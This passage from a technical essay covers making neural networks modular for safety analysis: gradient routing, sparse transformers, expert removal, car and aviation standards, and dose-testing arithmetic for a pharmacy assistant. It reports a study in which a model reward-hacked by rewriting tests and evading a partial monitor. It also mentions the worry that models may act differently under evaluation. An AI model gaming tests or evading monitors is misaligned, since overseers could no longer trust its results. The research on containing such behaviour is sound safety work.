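The second row supports the claim that the knowledge was concentrated in the deleted neurons. The first row should worry a safety engineer, because deleting them initially hurt the model's performance on general text more than on biology. A developer could remove these neurons deliberately and repair the rest of the model, but if they had failed while the model was in use, the whole model would have failed too.

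Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this by switching off the removable part while the model trained on some of the ordinary data, so the rest learned to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. After they removed this part, the model performed on general subjects as if it had received about 5 per cent less training. It also got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where its loss was higher than that of a model trained without the biology articles, though lower than that of one trained without articles on any of the four subjects.

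The biology did not come back easily. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the steps until each matched a model that had learned biology normally:

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology and related articles | 350 |
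| Gradient routing | 350 |

RMU hides a trained model's knowledge of an unwanted subject by scrambling the model's internal representations of it, whereas gradient routing seems to have kept such knowledge out of the remaining weights.

### Data that nobody labelled

Gradient routing is most useful when a developer can't label all the harmful data, since otherwise she could leave it out of training. Once the removable part has learned a subject from labelled examples, it also handles unlabelled examples of that subject, and most of what the network learns from them ends up in that part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

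Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the knowledge meant for removal stays in the rest of the network. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. After removal, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its own training had included 144 million unlabelled ones. The leakage, which is the ratio of these two numbers, was about 0.7 per cent, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

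*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a core that is always on, plus small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run can replace five runs that each leave out different data.

Each score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, the core scored 0.94 and the topics the researchers kept scored 0.95. A removed topic, stories about deadlines, scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 from leaving those stories out of the training data. Both scores are well above zero because general knowledge of English helps with any story. With labels for only half the data, the removed technical subjects averaged 0.60, compared with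 0.85 when the researchers filtered out the labelled examples.

The researchers could also switch on several modules at once without making any of them noticeably worse, even though they had never trained the model with all of them on. Separate LoRA adapters interfered with each other in the same test. With the modules, an analyst may not need to test every combination from scratch.

The separation is deliberately incomplete, because stricter isolation makes the modules less capable. In the experiment on technical subjects, half of the specialist batches also updated the core. The developer can adjust how much specialist training updates the core. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would erode the separation.

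### Removing a bad habit

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing during reinforcement learning to contain reward hacking. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return its solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor detected one way of cheating and missed the others.

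When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it but cheated in a different way on about 26 per cent of attempts. With gradient routing, the monitor didn't affect the reward. Training on attempts it flagged changed only a removable adapter, while training on other attempts changed both that adapter and a permanent one. The researchers also trained the permanent adapter on separate coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

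Before the adapter was removed, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before the training. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after the same adapter was removed, so the drop to almost no cheating depended on the routing.

In a related experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate recordings of another model's coding work, some of which contained cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even when the prompt encouraged it, and solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings. This is stronger evidence for containing an unwanted behaviour than for removing knowledge, because a habit of cheating probably overlaps less with honest work than one branch of biology does with another.

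### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. Its four main components had 41 connections in total, including those outside the circuit,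 which is few enough for an analyst to check each one.

Removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks they served, which is half of a double dissociation. The analyst would also need to know that other tasks survive, and she has reason to check because of the 32 connections that the quotation-mark circuit doesn't use.

In another case, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict a hazard. One model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Nothing in the circuit had failed, so this is the kind of hazard that Leveson says part-by-part testing misses. The researchers found it by studying how the parts worked together.

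Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. More complex circuits still contain neurons that serve several functions. The circuit for counting brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, excluding less important components with another 1,217. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

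If a developer fine-tunes only the nonzero weights of a sparse network and keeps the rest at zero, the fine-tuning cannot create new connections. Her list of connections stays valid, but she has to measure their strengths again.

### Why experts are not automatically specialists

Mixture-of-experts models already look modular. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token. The layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

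output = gate₁ × expert₁ + gate₂ × expert₂ + …

The gates are weights that the router calculates. The design saves computation, because most experts are idle for any one token.

But experts do not necessarily specialize. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens about evenly across the experts, and it can do that without separating functions at all. Suppose it assigns tokens to eight experts in turn. Each expert receives an eighth of the medical tokens and an eighth of the legal ones, so removing any expert damages performance on both subjects equally. Roland and colleagues cite earlier evidence that learned routers do not reliably separate subjects. Even if they did, the experts would still share the attention layers and the residual stream.

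*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) proposes training the router to group tokens with compatible gradients, which should reduce conflicts when one expert learns incompatible tasks. The method improved accuracy when researchers fine-tuned language models to classify English text. A safety analyst would still have to remove experts and measure the effects, because better accuracy is not evidence that an expert can fail without affecting other functions.

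A developer can also assign experts to subjects by hand. In an older design called DEMix, each subject has its own expert and there is no shared core. Roland and colleagues found that it did poorly when some subjects had little data, because every expert had to learn basic English separately. Cloud and colleagues found that removing a DEMix expert removed its subject from the network only when the researchers had labelled every example. Otherwise, the other expert had learned the subject from the unlabelled examples.

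### Adding experts to a finished model

Most of these methods require a developer to train a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead modified finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts in four steps:

1. Find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Copy them to create new experts, and weaken the originals.
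2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. General text runs without the new experts and changes only the old ones and the router.
3. During this training, penalise the router if it sends too little hazardous text to the new experts or ranks them too highly for general text.
4. Remove the new experts, then use a light round of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge left elsewhere.

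A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 83.2 per cent on a test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25. Removing the experts lowered that score by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than 3. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data and measured how much of the lost accuracy on the biology test returned.

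| Method | After removal | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

REX clearly holds up better, but the test models fine-tuning by the developer, who reattaches the hazardous experts, fine-tunes the complete model and removes them again before release. The experts are therefore present to absorb anything hazardous in the new data. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens when strangers retrain that version.

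The need for RMU in the last step also shows that the boundary is incomplete. The training that moves the knowledge leaves the attention layers unchanged, and some hazardous knowledge stays in them and in the original experts.

### Comparing the methods

The table judges each method against the requirements for subsystem analysis.

| Method | Can analysts list the parts? | Can they list the interfaces? | Can they bound a failure? | Does the analysis survive a change elsewhere? |
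|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring cost or activity-dependent noise | Yes, in small networks, but they must find out what each group does | Yes, if few connections cross between groups | Yes, by measuring those connections | Only if retraining keeps the penalty |
| Gradient routing | Only the functions chosen in advance | No, the core and modules share the residual stream | For removal of a module, if the core has trained without it | Partly, since changing the core can alter the modules |
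| Weight-sparse transformer | Yes, though some neurons have several jobs | Yes, every nonzero weight | Not yet, because circuits can share neurons | The connection list does, if zeros stay at zero |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | Yes, but without a clear function for each | No | Only by testing each expert | No |
| REX | Only the hazardous subject | No | For removal of the new experts, by testing general ability | Partly, since some knowledge returned |

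Gradient routing and REX are the most practical choices for a large language model today, because they add modest overhead and work on models with billions of parameters. They separate a few named functions and leave the rest of the network undivided. If a model learns a dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to label, that behaviour will probably be in the undivided part.

Weight-sparse transformers come closer to providing a full list of parts and connections, but the compute they need currently limits them to small models. A developer might still use one to study a narrow function. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. In an early test, changing the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string made the ordinary model much more likely to close it with the other kind.

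Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Their example is vaccine manufacture, which requires some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons.

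## Writing and judging a safety claim about part of a network

A developer who has found or built a separate module still has to write a claim about it and give a reviewer enough evidence to check that claim. Car engineers faced a similar problem several years before anyone proposed safety cases for language models. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, developers should organize software as a hierarchy of small, coherent components. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the usual components, such as lane detection and path planning, disappear when a developer instead trains one network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

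Salay and colleagues accept that an analyst may be able to find units with distinct functions inside such a network. They object that these units emerge from training and that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily, so an assessment of one unit may not hold for the next version. They recommend that the standard not encourage this "end-to-end" use, and they assume in the rest of their analysis that ordinary program code connects the trained components.

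They didn't measure how much the units change. "Arbitrarily" is probably too strong for fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights. In the three fine-tuned models that Haseeb and Tahir compared, the same few attention heads caused much of the misalignment. But an analyst who wants to reuse an old assessment still has to show that the structure it relied on is still present.

Salay and colleagues saw less difficulty with failure analysis. They reasoned that the standard's existing advice applies because a fault in a trained component can only make it give wrong outputs more often, and most software fails by giving wrong outputs. This reasoning works only if the engineer treats the whole network as one part.

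### Splitting a network at its concepts

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed dividing a network after training. They worked at Continental, a car parts supplier, and wanted to split a driving network into a part that describes the surroundings and a part that plans the route through them. They looked for places where the network's intermediate outputs match concepts that people understand, such as "pedestrian" or "foot". Their workflow has six steps:

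1. Identify the concepts that the network has learned.
2. Prune its connections radically, deleting those with small weights.
3. Use the remaining connections to work out which part of the network produces the concepts and which part interprets them.
4. Split the network there, with the concepts as the interface.
5. Test the pruned and split network, and retrain some of it if necessary.
6. Carry out a simpler safety assessment on each of the smaller parts.

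Schwalbe and Schels tested only whether they could detect concepts. They trained a small classifier to recognise 15 kinds of German traffic sign, which it did with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and searched one of its layers for directions that signalled the digits on speed limit signs. They scored each direction by dividing the overlap between the digit's predicted and true positions by the total area the two covered together. For the digit 3, the best training setup scored 0.47 on average, but only 0.09 without a preliminary round of training on balanced examples. They did not split the classifier or assess the safety of its parts.

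A score of 0.47 suggests that the layer represents the digit, but the layer would make a poor interface. If the second part received only the detected concepts, it would often get the digit's position wrong. If it also received the rest of the layer's activations, unlisted information would cross the boundary. The retraining in step 5 can also change the concepts identified in step 1, so the analyst would have to identify them again before assessing the parts. Lee and colleagues later split whole classifiers into components by another method, with mixed results.

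In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose building in the separation from the start. Each sensor would have its own encoder, a network that converts the sensor's data into a shared internal representation. If the camera failed, the car could still use lidar, which measures distance with a laser. But in the implementation they describe, software first aligns the lidar data with the camera image, and a single vision transformer then processes both. A fault in that transformer could disable both channels, much as one burst fan disabled three hydraulic systems on Flight 232. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work.

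### What current guidance asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, now gives the car industry guidance written specifically for AI. It covers the risk that a vehicle behaves dangerously because an AI element has a design error, a hardware fault or inadequate outputs. In its framework, developers derive safety requirements, examine the quality and completeness of their data, add measures to control failures, test the system and collect evidence for an assurance argument. The document covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so an engineer who wants to make a claim about part of a network has to find her own method for supporting it. In the worked example in BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), the component is an entire object detector.

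Aviation guidance is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the European regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. Industry is writing its own document, ED-324, on machine learning in aircraft systems. SAE International (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE, the European standards body developing it with SAE, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

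EASA (2026) expects developers to provide evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, including tests of robustness, monitoring in service and control over which version is in use. It adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. On this view, fine-tuning changes the model that the evidence describes, even if the developer meant to change only one behaviour.

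In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent of ISO 26262 or of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, so they must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### A claim about drug doses

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Customers find it curt, so the developer plans to fine-tune it on friendlier conversations. She claims in the safety case that "retraining this model's customer-service tone cannot change its answers on drug doses."

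The developer has to make the claim more specific before anyone can test it. A friendlier answer will use different words, so she has to define which differences count as a change. She might count a different amount, unit, interval or daily maximum, or a missing warning. She also has to name the model version, the instructions it receives, the medicines and languages covered, and the highest acceptable rate of such changes. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so she should also measure how often the original model's answers change when a question is repeated.

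Even then, the claim covers only changes from the original model. If the original model gives a wrong dose and the retrained one repeats it, the claim is true but the customer is still in danger. The safety case needs a separate claim that the original doses are correct.

To argue from the network's structure, the developer needs to find one part that handles tone and another that handles doses. The main evidence would be a double dissociation between them. She should also find the same two parts when she repeats the search with other random seeds, and check whether the rest of the network affects doses. If disabling the tone part changes doses, her claim that the parts are separate fails.

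An assistant's tone may well affect what it tells a patient about risk. A friendly assistant may be more reassuring, briefer or more confident than a curt one, and each of these habits can change what it says.

**Listing the interfaces.** The developer would have to trace how tone features influence dose answers across many kinds of question, and show that she had found every route. One route certainly exists, because the same sentence conveys both tone and dose. A change in tone could turn "Take two tablets every six hours, and no more than eight in a day" into "Just take two and you'll soon feel better!", which keeps the number of tablets but omits the daily maximum.

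Before any retraining, she can try to refute a claim of no connection by telling the original model to answer dose questions in a warmer tone. If the doses or warnings change, the connection already exists. If they stay the same, she has learned less, because retraining may activate a connection that the instruction did not.

To test her bound on dose errors, the developer can measure how far a trial fine-tune moves the tone activations, then disturb the original model's activations by the same amount and by twice as much. She records how often the dose changes and by how much, since a tenfold overdose matters more than a small rounding error. She also repeats the test with suspected backup components disabled. Her bound is wrong if a disturbance within this range causes more or larger errors than it allows.

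**Keeping the analysis valid.** After the real fine-tune, she has to repeat the earlier tests and compare the new dose answers with the original ones. Gradient routing could confine the training to chosen weights, but the rest of the network would still receive changed activations. Because of emergent misalignment, she also has reason to test behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. One reproducible change of dose would refute the original claim that retraining "cannot" change the answers. To refute a claim about a rate, a reviewer would need enough changed answers to show that the true rate is higher than claimed.

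All four parts of this argument have to be right. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a claim resting on seven independent parts needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall. The same calculation for four parts requires 98.7 per cent in each:

0.987 × 0.987 × 0.987 × 0.987 ≈ 0.95

With 90 per cent confidence in each part, overall confidence falls to 66 per cent. Nobody could justify 98.7 per cent confidence in a parts list for a large language model today, since the list changes with the random seed. The developer can still investigate the model's internals to find problems, but she must base her safety claim mainly on tests of the model's answers.

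### What 3,000 tests can show

Suppose the developer asks the retrained model 3,000 independent dose questions and finds no changes. If the true rate of changes were 0.1 per cent, the probability of this result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A higher rate would make a run with no failures even less likely, so she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. More generally, the upper limit after such a run is about three divided by the number of tests. If she had found one changed dose in the 3,000, the limit would have been about 0.16 per cent.

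Whether 0.1 per cent is acceptable depends on the setting. If the pharmacy's assistant answers 200,000 dose questions a year, that rate would mean 200 changed answers.

The limit also applies only to questions like those she tested. If 1 per cent of customers' questions are about children's doses, a representative sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. With no failures in 30 tests, the true failure rate for those questions could be as high as 9.5 per cent. To get the same 0.1 per cent limit for these questions, she needs to test 3,000 questions about children's doses alone.

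Now suppose that the safety case names 50 behaviours, and she wants to know in advance how retraining any one of them would affect each of the others. There are 50 × 49, or 2,450, ordered pairs. The order matters because retraining tone may change doses even if retraining doses leaves tone alone. At 3,000 tests per pair, the total is:

2,450 × 3,000 = 7,350,000 tests

At one second per test, one computer would finish in 85 days. A person who took a minute to check each answer would need 122,500 hours, or nearly 70 years of full-time work, so the developer would have to grade the answers automatically and check a sample by hand.

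The confidence level also applies to each pair separately. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent for every pair, about 120 pairs would still show no failures by chance. To be 95 per cent confident in all 2,450 limits at once, she would need about 10,800 tests per pair, or 26 million in total.

These results would be out of date as soon as she retrained the tone, because the 2,401 pairs that start from another behaviour would describe changes to a model she no longer used. Testing each version she intends to release makes more sense. Checking the other 49 behaviours in one retrained model takes 147,000 tests, and she doesn't need to know which parts of the network produce those behaviours.

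### Dividing the system around the model

A developer who can't separate two functions within a network can still assign them to separate models. The pharmacy could keep the original model for dose questions and send everything else to the friendlier one. Tone training would then not change the weights that produce the dose answers, so the original claim would still hold for every dose question sent to the original model.

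The program that sorts the questions is now the interface to analyse. If it misses one dose question in 1,000, and the friendlier model changes the dose in one of every 100 missed questions, customers receive a changed dose for one in every 100,000 dose questions. The developer has to measure how often the model changes the dose on the missed questions. Oddly worded questions may confuse both the sorting program and the model, so a rate measured on ordinary questions would probably be too low.

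Another option is an independent check, in which the pharmacy compares every number and warning in the output with an approved dose table before the customer sees the answer. EASA applies a similar principle to aviation organisations' AI tools, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The pharmacy's check would not be independent if it used a copy of the same language model.

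### Component safety cases

The pharmacy may be using a model that another company developed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The researchers asked whether RobotCorp could build its safety case on an existing one from Google DeepMind, which argued that models such as Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own.

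They found that it could not. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and relied on oversight there, which a customer does not get with the model. The researchers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Reviewers had also raised objections that nobody had resolved.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases, as manufacturers of industrial, automotive and railway components already do. Each case would state the assumptions behind its safety claim, what the customer must do to meet them, how the model is known to fail, and the exact configuration the developer tested. For the pharmacy, a component case might cover questions in English about adult doses of listed medicines, provided the pharmacy checks every dose against an approved table. A question about a child's dose would fall outside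 the claim, so the pharmacy would have to block it or gather its own evidence.

In the RobotCorp study, the team drew the boundary around the configured system, which includes the model, the software that runs it, its permissions, the monitoring of its code and the robots' own safeguards. RobotCorp does not assure Google's base model. If RobotCorp replaced Gemini 2.5 with a later version, the agent would not be allowed to add code to the product until RobotCorp had validated the new system.

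The study tests the method but doesn't show the robots would be safe. The team had 12 weeks and gathered no evidence that the new safeguards work, and it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in further safeguards and evidence. One serious objection was still open. The claim that the safeguards were sufficient together assumes that they share no way of failing. Even with a wider boundary, the team still needed to look for common causes of failure.

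### The York criticism

Researchers at the University of York agree that safety depends on the system around a model, but object to how AI developers have used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises cases that rest on a developer's failure to find dangerous behaviour before release. The researchers argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, not merely because it survived its test flights. They also say that developers treat hazards inconsistently. For example, it is unclear whether a model having the wrong goal always counts as a hazard, or only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

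A reviewer applying this criticism to the pharmacy could ask why the developer retrained the model that gives doses, whether the friendly training conversations omitted medical warnings, and who will respond if customers report errors a year later. The developer can't answer these questions by pointing to 3,000 successful tests.

The researchers also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. This is a good reason not to approve each stage in isolation, but a developer can divide an argument and still check that its parts fit together. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this themselves in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which links arguments about ethics, the wider system, models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. The pharmacy could use this structure even if its network has no modules.

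The York approach gives developers a broader view of what evidence to collect but doesn't show how to get reliable evidence about a network's internals. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

### Applying STPA to the pharmacy

Leveson's method, STPA, looks for dangerous commands and feedback. It suits the wider boundary because an analyst can apply it without knowing how the model produces its answers. At the pharmacy, the loss to prevent is harm to a customer, and the hazard is that she receives dangerous dose advice and nothing stops her from following it. The analyst draws a diagram linking the developer, pharmacists, assistant and customers, then asks how each command could become dangerous. The table shows two examples:

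| Command | Not given | Given when it should not be | Given too early | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a new version | A known dose error stays in use | The new version omits warnings | Pharmacists have not finished their checks | The version stays in use after complaints |
| Assistant states a dose | The customer guesses | The customer needs to see a pharmacist | The assistant has not asked about other medicines | The answer ends before the daily maximum |

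The last entry suggests an accident in which every component works as intended. The developer trains the assistant to give short, reassuring answers, and it learns to do so. Her dose tests compare only the number of tablets, so the new version passes even though it no longer mentions the daily maximum. Customers rate the friendlier answers higher, and the developer takes this as evidence that the change succeeded.

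The analyst can write specific safety requirements from this scenario without locating tone or dose features in the network. Dose tests must check the maximum dose and the warnings, and a pharmacist must be able to withdraw a version regardless of its customer ratings.

An STPA can also be so complex that a decision-maker may struggle to understand it, and Barrett and colleagues give an STPA of a coding agent as an example. The analysis depends on people thinking of the relevant scenarios. An analyst looking for the cause of a dangerous answer can examine the information the model received, but she may not be able to tell how the model represented that information or why it produced the answer.

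### What the wider boundary leaves unexplained

If the developer draws the boundary around the whole model, she can use ordinary safeguards and state clearly which version and uses her claim covers. But she can't exempt any behaviour from testing after an update, because she has no evidence that the part of the network that produces it is unchanged. If an answer about a dose changes, she can block it or retrain the model again, but she won't know whether retraining removed the cause or only hid it on the questions she tests.

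The wider boundary can't make up for unrepresentative tests either. One objection to the DeepMind case was that a model might recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. If the pharmacy's model did this, 3,000 correct answers would be weak evidence of what it tells customers. A check on every live answer would still protect customers from doses that conflict with the approved table, but not from bad advice that the check wasn't built to detect.
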